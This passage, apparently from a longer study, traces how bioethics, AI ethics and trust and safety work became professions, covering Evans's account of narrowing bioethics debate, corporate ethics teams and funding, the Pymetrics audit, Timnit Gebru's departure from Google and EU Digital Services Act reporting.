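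Evans also imagines a disability scholar who objects to a trial of cochlear implants because it might lead society to value deaf people less. A research review committee can consider whether the trial will hurt its subjects, but it has no way to consider that objection. The US rules for research review exclude it almost explicitly, because they instruct committees not to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's results, such as effects on public policy, among its risks.

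The theologian James Gustafson anticipated the change in the late 1970s, when he complained that religious ethicists had begun to answer narrow questions framed by scientists, such as whether to switch off one patient's respirator. He thought this was not so different from asking whether carpenters' helpers in Kansas City should earn $8.20 or $8.55 an hour.

### Where the profession is secure

Evans later divided bioethics into four jurisdictions, in Abbott's sense of the word.

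| Jurisdiction | Typical question | Who uses the answer | The profession's position, according to Evans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare ethics consultation | Should doctors end this patient's life support? | Hospital staff, patients and families | Secure |
| Research bioethics | Does this trial protect its subjects? | Research review committees | Secure |
| Public policy bioethics | Should the government allow human gene editing? | Officials and legislators | In crisis |
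| Cultural bioethics | Should parents genetically enhance their children? | The public and academics | Open to other professions |

Cultural bioethics is the only area where people still regularly debate ends. In the first two jurisdictions, the principles are so well established that few people question them, and in research they have the force of law.

Evans's *The History and Future of Bioethics* (2012) is about the profession's crisis in public policy. Evans counted eleven federal bioethics commissions since 1974. The early ones caused little controversy, but conservatives dismissed two later ones on embryos and cloning, and liberals attacked President George W. Bush's council. A bioethicist who reviewed the book for Commonweal describes how religious believers who could not get the profession to listen to them turned to activism and began competing with it for influence over policy.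 Evans proposes that bioethicists give up some of their policy work.

Bioethicists may keep even their secure jurisdictions only as long as they don't antagonise powerful people. BioEdge's *Is a day of doom looming for bioethics?* reports on a later article in which Evans warned bioethicists to be clear about the basis of their authority before telling powerful people that ethics requires them to act against their own interests. Ethicists can't prove their claims the way an engineer can show that a hospital building will fall down.

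### Industry money

By the late 1990s, drug and biotechnology companies were paying some bioethicists for advice and funding some university centres. In 2001 the philosopher Carl Elliott attacked the practice in a magazine article, *Pharma Buys a Conscience*. He worried that companies would use bioethicists for public relations while the public took these bioethicists for independent critics. Defenders replied that companies make decisions with moral consequences, and that bioethicists who refuse to work with them have no say in those decisions. In 2002 a task force from two professional societies judged paid consulting acceptable, with safeguards such as disclosure.

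One incident partly supports the critics. In 2000, the Hastings Center's journal published a set of articles that included criticism of how doctors used the antidepressant Prozac. Eli Lilly, which made the drug, then ended its yearly gift of $25,000 to the centre. The journal had published the articles despite the gift, but a company that gives only to centres it likes could still help those centres outgrow the rest, as in Holman and Bruner's model.

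Donors other than companies also have preferences. In 2006 Arthur Caplan, director of the University of Pennsylvania's bioethics centre, emailed its "friends" saying that its staff were making politicians more likely to support embryonic stem cell research. A former member of Bush's council quotes the email in The New Atlantis' *On Bioethics in Public*. The former member sees nothing improper in such an appeal for support, but doubts that people who write one can accuse others of politicising bioethics.

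### Did officials really cause the narrowing?

Evans's systematic data cover a single technology and stop in 1995. Lammers (2002) adds in *Squelching moral debate* that *Playing God?* does not cover bioethicists in hospitals. Genetic engineering may also be an unusual case. Nobody could genetically engineer human beings in the 1960s, and it is easy to debate the purpose of a technology that doesn't exist. When doctors began the first approved trial of gene therapy in 1990, somebody had to decide which patients could take part and at what risk. Questions about means would have multiplied then even without a commission.

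There is some evidence of the same change elsewhere in bioethics. *Adapt or perish?*, an article about European research funding, contrasts the 1970s, when single authors wrote sweeping attacks on medicine, with the 1980s, when professional ethicists sought consensus on cases, dilemmas and principles. This supports Evans's description of the change more than his explanation of it.

Wolpe, who worked at the Pennsylvania centre, called *Playing God?* excellent but imperfect. He objected that Evans classed people as bioethicists only if they argued in the thin way, which would leave out Paul Ramsey and Joseph Fletcher, whom most bioethicists regard as founders of the field. If so, bioethicists argue thinly by definition. But the finding that thin arguments took over the policy debate does not depend on who counts as a bioethicist. Wolpe also objected that the commissions' language closely resembled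 that of the Nuremberg Code of 1947 and the Declaration of Helsinki of 1964. Both documents are about experiments on people, though, so they can't easily explain why the same style of argument spread to genetic engineering.

Historians also disagree about who wanted the commissions. In Evans's version, the commissions protected scientists from legislators. *Bioethics as a Governance Practice* follows the historian David Rothman, who described medical witnesses telling Congress that outsiders were not competent to judge them and that the hearings were wasting their time. Frustrated politicians then set up commissions on which doctors were a minority. The commissions may have both taken power from doctors and spared scientists from stricter laws. Evans's main point holds whoever wanted the commissions, because the commissioners had to write something that officials could use.

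Bush's council, which met 36 times between 2002 and 2009, is a harder test of Evans's argument because it was a government body that did debate ends. Bush instructed it to set out competing moral positions and said it did not have to reach a consensus. At its first meeting, it spent a whole session on a short story by Nathaniel Hawthorne. So a government audience doesn't always lead to thin arguments, and a commission's instructions make a difference. But critics called the council politically stacked and complained that few of its members had made their names as bioethicists. The Obama administration replaced it with a commission that was supposed to offer practical policy options, which is roughly what Evans would have predicted.

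Theology may have lost influence partly because its arguments were bad, but that can't be the whole explanation. Ritola notes that "playing God" is very hard to define. If it means any interference with nature, people do it every day, and if it means doing something supernatural, nobody can. Evans replies in *What is Bioethics?* that whether an argument is good or bad depends on its social context, but some arguments are muddled in every context. He has better evidence in an early summary of the research for *Playing God?*, which reported that secular arguments had also declined. These included deontological arguments, which hold that an act can be wrong in itself, whatever its consequences, and which philosophers still take seriously.

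Finally, a society whose members disagree about religion and morality may need thin principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics* notes that members of a policy group are unlikely to agree on a moral theory. Wolpe thinks that a public commission in a liberal democracy is probably the wrong place to debate ultimate ends, and that the debate belongs in newspapers, in pulpits and around watercoolers. Evans agrees with much of this, and says that official bodies should not adopt a theological idea of autonomy unless most of the population shares it. But he complains that nobody has found out whether the public would choose the four principles.

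Wolpe seems right that officials need terms that people of different faiths can accept. It doesn't follow that they need these four principles, or that they must ignore a technology's effects on society.

### The comparison with France

The French government also wanted ethical advice, but it did not create a market for professional bioethicists. After the birth of the first French baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation, President François Mitterrand set up a national ethics committee in 1983. Its first six presidents were all doctors or scientists. In *Why Are There No Clinical Ethicists in France?*, Mino (2001) compared French and American hospital ethics committees for the French health ministry and was intrigued that France had no counterpart to America's prominent professional ethicists. Official bodies do much of this work instead. According to *Creation and use of organoids in biomedical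 research and healthcare*, people in France see bioethics mostly as "institutional" rather than as a university discipline.

French writers followed the government's agenda too. *Bioethics in France*, a survey of what they published between 1991 and 1993, found that most of it concerned ideas in the bills then before Parliament. But these ideas differed from the American ones and included dignity, unpaid donation and the inviolability of the human body, as well as consent. Someone using them can object directly to the sale of a kidney, even if both buyer and seller benefit, whereas an American principlist would have to show that the sale hurt someone, was unfair or lacked free consent.

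So a government audience can influence what bioethicists write about without pushing them towards the American list. Evans's explanation allows for this, because he cites the historian Theodore Porter, who observed that Americans expect officials to follow rules, while people in other countries trust them to use their judgement.

France did without a bioethics profession, but its debate was no more open. Patients' and disability associations had no representatives on the national ethics committee until 2022, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Des représentants associatifs intègrent le Comité consultatif national d’éthique*. The philosopher Fagot-Largeault (2015) thought the bioethics laws had "short-circuited ethical reflection". France and the United States also differ in religion, law and health care, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of having a profession. But it does suggest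 that where there are no professional ethicists, their role may go to doctors, scientists and lawyers before it goes to the public.

### What research subjects and patients gained

Every American institution that takes government research money must have an institutional review board, a committee that examines each study on people before it starts. A university that ignores the Belmont principles could lose its federal research funding, which gives the duty to get consent a force that no theologian's essay could. A review board that followed the rules would have to reject a study like Tuskegee today, because the researchers relied on keeping their subjects ignorant.

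Thin principles helped make this possible, because a committee can check whether a consent form mentions the risks, but it could not review many applications if its members first had to agree on what a human being is. The early debate about ends was richer, but it did not stop the Tuskegee study, which continued until a newspaper exposed it.

Doctors also became more open with patients. In a 1961 survey by the psychiatrist Donald Oken, 90% of doctors preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. When Dennis Novack and colleagues repeated the questions for a study published in 1979, 97% preferred to tell them. Bioethicists were only partly responsible for this change, because it came before the four principles were well known and before many hospitals had an ethicist.

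### What to expect of a newer field

The history of bioethics suggests that the first thing to look at in a newer field is who has to act on its advice. If they are officials or managers, they will probably want a short list of goals that everyone seems to share, each with a procedure that staff can carry out and an inspector can check. Harm to an identifiable person fits such a list better than harm to a whole society or to later generations. People who prefer to ask whether anyone should build a technology may go elsewhere, as the theologians did, even though nobody has refuted them. The experts who remain will then look more united than the field really is.

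The field should be most secure where the law requires a routine task, and least secure where it advises a government on something that divides voters. Its principles are also likely to be ones its hosts can accept. Evans argues that doctors already believed in doing good and avoiding harm, that they adapted fairly easily to autonomy, and that justice has never had much influence in bioethics. In AI, the host is often a company, which has less need than a government agency to look democratic. It might therefore accept a less universal list of principles, but it has more reason to avoid any that would stop it from selling a product.

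The commissioners settled on their principles in the 1970s, when few people earned a living from bioethics. The genome funding came more than a decade later and certification about forty years later, so neither can have started the narrowing, though both may have helped to sustain it. If the newer fields develop in the same order, the range of problems they consider should start to shrink when governments or companies first ask for advice, well before anyone needs a certificate to give it. If a field had advised the makers of a technology for years and still openly debated whether they should make it, that would be good evidence that bioethics is a poor guide to the newer fields.

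## How did AI ethics become a job, and what did the job leave out?

In 2014 a few computer scientists started a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning (FATML). Most of their colleagues assumed that people were biased and algorithms weren't, and "thought it was silly to work on this", as one founder, Moritz Hardt, recalls in Simonite's *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021). Within five years, large technology companies were publishing ethical principles, hiring people to apply them, and sponsoring a conference that had grown partly out of the workshop.

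### From scandals to job titles

A run of scandals turned AI ethics into a job. In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending, wrongly marked black defendants as future offenders more often than white ones. The software's maker disputed the analysis. In February 2018 Joy Buolamwini, a student at MIT, and Timnit Gebru, a researcher at Microsoft, published Gender Shades, a study of services from IBM, Microsoft and others that guess a person's gender from a photograph. It found that the services were almost always right about white men but often wrong about black women. That same year, the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke over the use of Facebook data in politics, and Google employees revolted against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage.

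Google decided not to renew the contract and announced seven principles for its AI work, and Microsoft posted six. Both companies began reviewing cloud computing deals for ethical problems. In 2019, Google, Microsoft, DeepMind, Spotify and Twitter sponsored the new conference, now called FAccT. Universities set up institutes such as AI Now at New York University, and companies paid for some of the new research centres.

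According to Evans, the debate in bioethics was wide at first and narrowed once officials began to ask for advice, whereas AI ethics was narrow from the start. At the 2016 workshop, most speakers discussed definitions of fairness that a programmer could write into code, and said less about how racism or economic pressure might shape a system. Jobs on corporate ethics teams can't explain this narrow focus, because Google did not form its Ethical AI team until late 2017. The speakers' training is a likelier cause, although companies may have had some influence, since Microsoft and Google were already sponsoring the workshop.

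The field then widened, partly inside Google. Gebru joined the company in 2018 to lead its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, and the two persuaded executives to let them hire sociologists and anthropologists. In published papers, team members urged AI researchers to draw on critical race theory and questioned the industry's obsession with scale.

An employer can influence which problems researchers choose without forbidding any. For an early paper at Google, Mitchell studied whether software could detect smiles equally well on people of different races and genders, and chose smiles partly because people associate them with good things. The paper still took rounds of meetings with lawyers.

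### The people who owned ethics

In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) call the people in the new jobs "ethics owners", after the company slang for the person responsible for a project. They interviewed 17 people at well-known companies with more than 1,000 employees and large offices in California. Fifteen led teams or had ethics as part of a senior role, while the other two were outspoken employees who supervised nobody. Most had a background in computer science, and nearly all said outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed.

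Metcalf and colleagues found three beliefs, which they call logics, throughout the interviews. One was meritocracy, the belief that success proves ability and that able people can apply their ability to anything. On this view, engineers are the right people to judge the ethics of what they build, and they can ignore a legislator who doesn't understand the technical details. Companies then favour training and checklists, which help individuals make good decisions but also make it easy to blame those individuals when something goes wrong.

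Another was technological solutionism, the belief that social problems have technical solutions. A management consultant told the interviewers that an AI system will cause no trouble if its makers have curated the data and checked it for bias. Moss later objected that many of the most stubborn harms come from "products that work exactly as intended", according to *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020), a report from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI.

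The third was market fundamentalism, the belief that the market rewards the best ideas and sets the limits of what a company can do. One interviewee said that ethics never makes money but "can save you a lot of money". A research leader warned that if an ethics process got in the way and added no value, people wouldn't follow it, because nobody required them to.

Ethics owners also struggled to find a place in their companies. Lawyers, safety staff, content moderators and policy teams already handled related problems, so ethics owners looked for gaps. Metcalf and colleagues write that, in practice, ethics came to mean whatever "the organization is not yet doing but is capable of doing".

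That definition excludes problems that another department already handles, even badly, and problems that the company could not solve without becoming a different business. An ethics owner at a social network might get a warning added to a post, for example, but could hardly propose that the network stop selling advertising. This resembles the problem without a treatment in the extension of Abbott's theory, except that here the client is the practitioner's own employer.

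The work could still have some practical effect. One interviewee turned the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a guideline for screening out objectionable customers. An employee can apply that guideline, though the Declaration's drafters could not have enforced it.

Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common these attitudes were. Metcalf and colleagues also had no comparison group, and ethicists who work for a hospital or a ministry may look for gaps in the same way. Their interviews are better evidence of how the narrowing happens than of its extent. The narrowing they describe doesn't depend on bad faith, since they saw no reason to doubt that people in these companies were trying to do ethical work.

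### What employers asked for

Job adverts show what companies thought they were buying. Rismani and Moon (2023), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, analysed 79 adverts from March 2020 to March 2022 and interviewed 14 people who held such jobs. These were the most common roles:

| Role | Adverts | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Technical researcher | 24 | Research on fairness, explainability, privacy, safety and alignment |
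| Researcher in law, philosophy or social science | 14 | Impact assessments; turning policy into practice |
| Data scientist | 10 | Testing models for fairness and transparency |
| Engineer | 8 | Building tools that check for bias and safety problems |
| Manager | 7 | Adding ethics steps to product development |
| Director | 4 | Strategy for the whole company |
| Policy analyst | 4 | Interpreting and applying laws and policies |

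Of the 79 adverts, 42 were for technical researchers, data scientists and engineers. Most adverts for technical researchers required a doctorate in computer science or a related field, but often listed experience of putting AI ethics into practice as desirable rather than required. Even adverts for researchers in law, philosophy and social science required some programming and data analysis. Adverts for managers mostly mentioned technical degrees too, but employers sometimes hired people who did not fit their adverts. Most of the managers whom Rismani and Moon interviewed had studied subjects such as philosophy, media or policy and had taught themselves AI ethics.

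Rismani and Moon noticed only small omissions, such as the lack of emphasis on communication skills in adverts for engineers. A larger omission is that no role in their list of duties includes deciding whether the company should build or release a system. This is weak evidence, because Rismani and Moon weren't looking for that omission and a job can carry powers that its advert doesn't mention. But the interviews also suggest that practitioners lacked this power. They said they had to keep answering questions such as "why do we need to pay for ethics assessments?", which people with a veto would presumably hear less often.

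The sample itself has a technical slant, because one of the search terms was for fairness or transparency researchers and engineers. All the adverts were in English, from companies in North America and Europe. Some came from 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation associated with AI safety. Several roles covered safety or alignment as well as fairness, so employers did not separate the two fields as sharply as the researchers did.

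### How a complaint shrinks to fit a test

Some people object to all hiring software because, they say, it gives employers even more power over applicants and a defence against discrimination claims. Pymetrics sold such software. Applicants completed tasks rather like IQ test questions, and a model scored how closely their answers resembled those of current employees whom the employer considered successful.

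At FAccT in 2021, researchers at Northeastern University and people from Pymetrics published an audit of the company's software. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) criticises this audit at length and lets readers see how the complaint narrowed.

1. The objection "employers should not choose people this way" asks for a decision that no employee of Pymetrics could make without closing down the product.
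2. "The software is unfair" is something the company can work on, but only if somebody defines fairness.
3. US guidelines from 1978 supply a definition. An employer's procedure has an "adverse impact" if it selects any race, sex or ethnic group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. If the software passes 50 of every 100 men, it must pass at least 40 of every 100 women.
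4. The auditors measure the rates, and the software meets the standard.

Every step is reasonable, and the last one gives a company a clear, usable answer. But a program that rejected applicants at random would normally pass the test. The test also doesn't show whether the software picks good workers, whether rejected applicants can appeal, or how the software treats disabled people, whom the definition doesn't mention.

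Young and colleagues also objected to how the audit came about. Pymetrics paid for it and set its scope, and four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. One of the university researchers sat on FAccT's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper. Pymetrics later advertised its product as "independently audited". Young and colleagues doubted that anyone would have submitted the paper if the software had failed the audit, which is plausible but impossible to check.

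In their defence, the auditors disclosed the funding and the limits on their work, and they stated that Pymetrics did not alter their methods or results. They saw source code that companies normally keep secret. The four-fifths rule came from a body of law that activists spent decades fighting for, not from Pymetrics, and a narrow rule gives a rejected applicant something definite to prove in court. FAccT also published Young and colleagues' attack on the audit a year later, so the wider objection remained within the field.

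### Who pays the academics?

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) doubted that academics are free to ask the questions that company ethicists can't, and compared the technology industry's funding of research with the tobacco industry's. They examined the public CVs of tenure-track computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, and found 49 who had published at least one paper on AI ethics since 2015. Of the 33 for whom they had enough information, 19 (58%) had at some point received direct research funding from a large technology company. When they also counted student fellowships and past jobs, including internships, 32 of the 33 with known histories had some financial tie to such a company.

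Because 16 cases in this small group are unknown, the share with direct funding could be anywhere from 39% to 71%. Young and colleagues later described the finding as "a large majority" of AI ethics faculty at top American departments. The data on direct funding don't support a claim that strong, and one of the four universities is in Canada.

The comparison with other researchers weakens the case further. Among professors who worked on any kind of AI and whose funding was known, 48 of 83 (also 58%) had received money directly from companies. Companies seem to have funded AI researchers in general rather than singling out ethicists. Abdalla and Abdalla recognised that the industry's general interest in AI might confound their results. They also said they could not prove any intention to influence research, and that the analogy with tobacco was imperfect because many people think technology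 companies have done more good than harm.

Their figures show that many academics had a conflict of interest, but not that it changed what they studied. Testing that would require comparing the topics of funded and unfunded professors, preferably starting before the funding began, because companies might pick people whose work they already like, as in Holman and Bruner's model.

FAccT has published more detailed financial accounts than most conferences. Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023), in *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, report that it raised $365,000 from sponsors in 2022, nearly half of what it spent, and that companies gave 71% of the sponsorship money. Sponsors had no say in which papers the conference accepted, but 18 of the 72 members of its steering committee had ties to companies that often sponsored it. Microsoft (2022) listed nine of the committee's members among its contributions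 to that year's conference. The nine included Barocas and danah boyd, one of the three people who interviewed ethics owners.

The steering committee could reject sponsors, and in 2022 it turned down Google and Meta. But it accepted $75,000 from DeepMind, which shares a parent company with Google. Barocas and Hildebrandt admitted that the committee might be rejecting only companies that had recently been in the news.

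They listed six risks of sponsorship: it could distort the research agenda, damage the integrity of research, lend sponsors legitimacy, put people off attending, steer careers towards the sponsors and leave the conference open to pressure. An anonymous respondent to *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), a survey of 60 people involved in the conference, described the first risk from a researcher's perspective: "Some questions are not asked or are difficult to ask within industrial research."

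Refusing the money would have drawbacks too. In 2022, the conference spent $190,000 on travel and accessibility grants, slightly more than it collected in registration fees. Without sponsors, it would have had to raise its fees or cut the grants, which would have excluded some of the students, activists and scholars from poorer countries whom critics such as Young and colleagues want to hear more from. Foundations are not fully independent either, because many depend on fortunes made in technology and invest in technology companies. If the conference asked them for more, it would also be competing with civil society groups that have no other source of funding.

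### Timnit Gebru's paper

In 2020 Google's Ethical AI team had a reputation for work that "often challenged mainstream AI practices", according to MIT Technology Review (2020). That autumn Gebru, Mitchell and several colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. The paper was a critical survey, with no new experiments, of large language models, the type of system behind today's chatbots. It discussed the energy the models consume and the biases they pick up from collections of text "too large to document". Google was already using such a model in its search engine.

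In late November a Google executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. Gebru and Google agree about that request (Fortune, 2020), but they disagree about most of what else happened.

The two accounts come from their emails to colleagues, which Platformer published in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Gebru wrote that more than 30 researchers had received the paper for comment and that the public relations and policy staff had known about it for two months. By her account, a senior manager then called a meeting at a few hours' notice and announced that "it has been decided" that the paper must be withdrawn. She could not find out who had objected, and at first she heard the criticisms only when a manager read them aloud to her.

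Jeff Dean, head of Google's AI research, wrote that the authors had shared the paper one day before the deadline instead of the required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. The reviewers thought it ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru then threatened to resign unless Google revealed whom it had consulted, and Google accepted the resignation.

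Gebru had offered to take her name off the paper if Google explained the review and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise, she would leave after a transition. Google replied that her employment should end sooner, and cited an email in which she had told a mailing list of female colleagues and their allies to stop working on the company's diversity documents. Gebru said she had been fired.

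The order to withdraw the paper is better evidence of what Google would let its ethicists study than the departure is, because the order came before the ultimatum and the email. Those two, along with two years of arguments about the treatment of women and black employees, make it hard to tell how much the departure had to do with the research.

Dean's reasons for that order may have been sincere, but they don't explain it well. When a reviewer finds missing citations, authors normally add them, and Gebru had asked how to revise the paper. Dean had known about the paper since October, and the conference's reviewers, who had no stake in Google's products, accepted it.

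Simonite could not establish who made the decision or why. A Google employee who knew the review process said that resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising. Others suspected that rival "responsible AI" teams, with closer ties to product staff, thought Gebru's group was intruding on their area of work. If so, this was a jurisdictional dispute within one company. Both explanations could be true, since a team that works closely with product managers is likely to learn which subjects the managers dislike.

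If the employee was right, Google tolerated papers about racism and the harms of scale in general, but objected when one dealt with a technology it was building into its main product. One paper can't prove that without a comparison of how Google handled equally critical papers about products that mattered more and less to its revenue. At least one other Google researcher made a similar complaint. Nicholas Carlini protested that company lawyers had toned down a later paper on language models and removed references to Google's own technology.

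Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised to look into the departure. In February 2021 the company also dismissed Mitchell, saying she had taken confidential documents. She had been searching old emails for evidence of discrimination. Google put its responsible AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak, and Dean promised a clearer process for approving papers, NDTV reported. A company source told Simonite that work on sensitive or commercial topics would now need more input from lawyers and product teams. Clearer rules might have prevented the argument over notice, but these rules also gave more say to the people with the most to lose from a critical paper.

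### What insiders changed

But insiders changed products in ways outsiders could not. Gmail's feature for suggesting short replies tended to write "he" when an email mentioned an engineer. A member of the Ethical AI team quietly raised this with an engineer on the project, and after further conversations Google removed gendered pronouns from the suggestions. Mitchell, Gebru and their colleagues also invented Model Cards, short documents that state where a model works well and where it fails, and Google's cloud division began publishing them. When product teams had no engineers to spare for a safeguard, Mitchell sometimes wrote the code.

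In-house ethics teams sometimes won more than small changes. Microsoft and Amazon sold face recognition for almost any purpose, including policing. Google's Ethical AI team helped persuade the company to offer only a limited service that recognised public figures, and to sell it only to media companies it had vetted. Google thus ruled out most uses of the technology, though not all, and gave up possible revenue to its competitors.

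Insiders have probably had more successes of this kind than are publicly known. Metcalf and colleagues point out that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, whereas scandals become public. But outsiders gave insiders much of their influence. Gender Shades publicly embarrassed IBM and Microsoft, and most ethics owners said they had their jobs because of pressure like that.

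### Since the first teams

These interviews and adverts all predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and describe the first generation of the job. Some companies have since cut their teams, and newcomers can now take certificates in AI governance.

In August and September 2024, Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer surveyed 414 people from 43 countries, most of them in AI development, for *Ethics Practices in AI Development* (2025). By then, ethics work had spread well beyond specialists, and people tended to see the part of it that their own job could handle. Managers wrote guidelines and organised training, developers tested models on different groups of people, and security staff relied mostly on encryption and access controls. Participants were describing their own work, so they may have made it sound better than it was. Baldwin and colleagues also cite research by Reuel and others which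 found that companies can look better prepared on paper than they are in practice.

The field has kept growing in universities, as the rising number of FAccT papers shows, and its questions have broadened since 2016. Deborah Raji came to the subject as a programmer at a start-up, after finding that a filter for nudity and violence flagged pictures of people of colour too often. In October 2026 Stanford HAI announced that Raji was joining the institute to study who is responsible when AI causes harm, which cannot be determined by comparing error rates.

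## Why did trust and safety turn towards compliance?

Ethics owners struggled to get colleagues to follow their processes because nobody required it. Trust and safety staff have been able to point to legal requirements for much longer. Companies set up many of the early teams partly to comply with statutes such as America's Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, according to TSPA's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*. So compliance, meaning work done to show that an organisation meets legal or formal requirements, has always been part of the job. It now takes up much more of the job, and people in the field disagree about whether this has left users worse off.

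### From volunteers to a workforce

In the internet's early days, network administrators and volunteers often dealt with harassment and other abuse, as Badiei, Feerst and Sullivan recount in *Toward a Common Baseline Understanding of Trust and Safety Terminology* (2023). American companies that later hired people for this work could organise it as they liked, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) protects online services from most liability for what their users post and does not specify how they must moderate it.

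In *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* (2024), Daphne Keller describes her work as a lawyer at Google in 2004. A fraternity complained that somebody had revealed its secret handshake, and a Turkish politician wanted Google to suppress critical news reports. Google refused the politician, and he went away. By the 2010s, large platforms could no longer work like this. Tens of thousands of contractors around the world had to apply the same rule about artistic nudity, so the rule had to be simple and concrete. According to Lawfare, Twitter's staff agonised over whether each important decision was consistent with earlier ones. Much of the standardisation that people now blame on regulators began because platforms had too many posts to judge one by one.

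Companies kept their rules and methods mostly secret because users had threatened and stalked moderators, and because publishing the rules would have helped spammers evade them. People learned the job from mentors or in conversations over coffee.

### Who pays for the field's institutions

The secrecy became a problem when politicians started writing laws about content moderation. In 2017 Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, was stunned by how little the drafters of one American bill knew about the subject. Goldman recalls in *A Pre-History of the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA)* that organising a conference where companies would share facts and figures on the record took ten months and more than 100 phone calls. A dozen companies presented in February 2018, and more than 200 people came.

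An existing professional association then hired Goldman to study the market for serving these workers, but decided not to enter it right away. Goldman went ahead with Clara Tsao, who had worked on content moderation in government, and Adelin Cai, who had presented for Pinterest at the conference. They launched TSPA in 2020 with founding sponsors from the internet industry.

In 2021 a group of companies launched the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, which wrote a glossary and a framework of good practice. The framework became an international standard, ISO's *The safe framework* (2025), which recommends how services can manage risks from content and conduct, and assess whether they are doing so. The Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research centre that has since wound down, started a journal, an annual research conference and a consortium for sharing course material. It stated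 its aim in the title of a web page, *Creating an Academic Discipline in Online Trust & Safety*.

| Institution | Began | Main products | Who pays or hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSPA | 2020 | Conferences, a curriculum, a list of abuse types | Founding sponsors from the internet industry |
| Digital Trust & Safety Partnership | 2021 | Glossary (2023); framework behind the ISO standard (2025) | Partner companies |
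| Stanford's journal, conference and teaching consortium | By 2022 | Research papers and course material | Hosted by a university research centre |

Companies had reason to pay for the first two, since they employ nearly everyone who would use them. Most of these people don't belong to TSPA, the field's professional organisation. Citron and Waldman (2026), in *The Evolution of Trust and Safety*, put its membership at more than 2,000, and TSPA puts the workforce at over 100,000.

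### Whose problems are in the standard?

The partnership's glossary shows how a field decides which problems belong to it. An early draft defined "data protection", but the editors removed it because they thought the term belonged to privacy professionals, who have their own association and glossary. They also dropped "denial of service", an attack that floods a website with traffic, because information security specialists had already defined it. In Abbott's terms, the editors were respecting other professions' jurisdictions.

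Badiei and colleagues kept copyright among the terms they defined, since moderators deal with it constantly. A Canadian legal clinic complained that the draft definition put copyright owners ahead of the public, and the editors accepted many of the clinic's suggested changes. Australia's online safety regulator objected that many definitions were "very U.S.-centric". Nearly everyone involved lived in the United States or worked for a company headquartered there. Badiei and colleagues acknowledged the problem and removed American law from the definitions.

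They also said openly that they were describing how practitioners already used each term, and argued that nobody can improve current practice without first understanding it. That is reasonable for a glossary, but it will miss any harm that no company works on, because practitioners have no word for it. During the public consultation, an Argentine research centre similarly argued that trust and safety is a way of grouping certain practices inside private companies, and that calling it a discipline would wrongly suggest broad agreement about which problems matter.

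Hallinan, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Priorities and exclusions within Trust and Safety industry standards*, compared TSPA's list of abuse types with the published rules of 12 livestreaming platforms. The list matched their rules well overall, especially those of Twitch and YouTube. It covered only part of the rules of AfreecaTV, a Korean service, and of adult camming sites, where performers broadcast sexual content.

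An invented example shows why this could matter. Moderators on a general video site look for nudity and remove it. On a camming site, customers pay for nudity, and a moderator may be more concerned about viewers who secretly record performers or pressure them into acts they have refused. Someone trained on a list of problems made for the general site would have the wrong priorities on the camming site. The profession would not count the performers' problems as part of its work, even though they are as real as a YouTuber's.

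Hallinan and colleagues' comparison can't show why TSPA's list matches the rules of Twitch and YouTube. TSPA may have drawn on the rules of large platforms, platforms may have borrowed from TSPA, or similar services may have similar problems. YouTube was moderating videos long before TSPA existed, so the list probably drew on platforms' rules more than it shaped them. Published rules also don't show what moderators actually remove. There would be better evidence that the list changes which problems count if a small or foreign service had rewritten its rules to match it and stopped working on problems specific to that service.

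### What happens to one removed comment

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has done more than any professional body to standardise trust and safety work. It requires online platforms to explain and report their moderation decisions, and puts extra duties on those with at least 45 million users in the EU. To show what this involves, Keller imagines that a gay man in Lisbon greets a friend under a YouTube video with the word "queer", and YouTube removes the comment because it mistakes the word for an insult.

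1. YouTube removes the comment and sends the man a "statement of reasons". It will probably cite its own rules rather than the law. In the first half of 2025, platforms took 99% of their decisions to enforce their own terms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).
2. YouTube fills in a form for the Commission, the EU's executive. The form, which the European Commission's *API and Schema* sets out, asks what the platform did, on what grounds, to what type of content, and whether software made the decision. YouTube must also choose one of 16 categories. "Illegal or harmful speech" is probably the closest.
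3. The entry goes into a public database. Platforms must leave out personal data, and the entry doesn't include the comment itself.
4. Twice a year, YouTube publishes a report with its total numbers of removals, complaints and so on.
5. Once a year, YouTube assesses the "systemic risks" of its service, such as risks to children or to freedom of expression, and an outside firm audits its compliance. An auditor told Keller that he would not ask whether a rule was right, but what process led to it and "what data and metrics justify it".

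Keller noticed in 2024 that a platform could report "gender-based violence" but had no category for violence over sexual orientation. The Commission has since revised the list, which now includes "cyber violence against women" but still has no category for attacks on gay people. A platform can add an optional keyword for hatred based on protected characteristics. It can also choose "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", currently the most common category.

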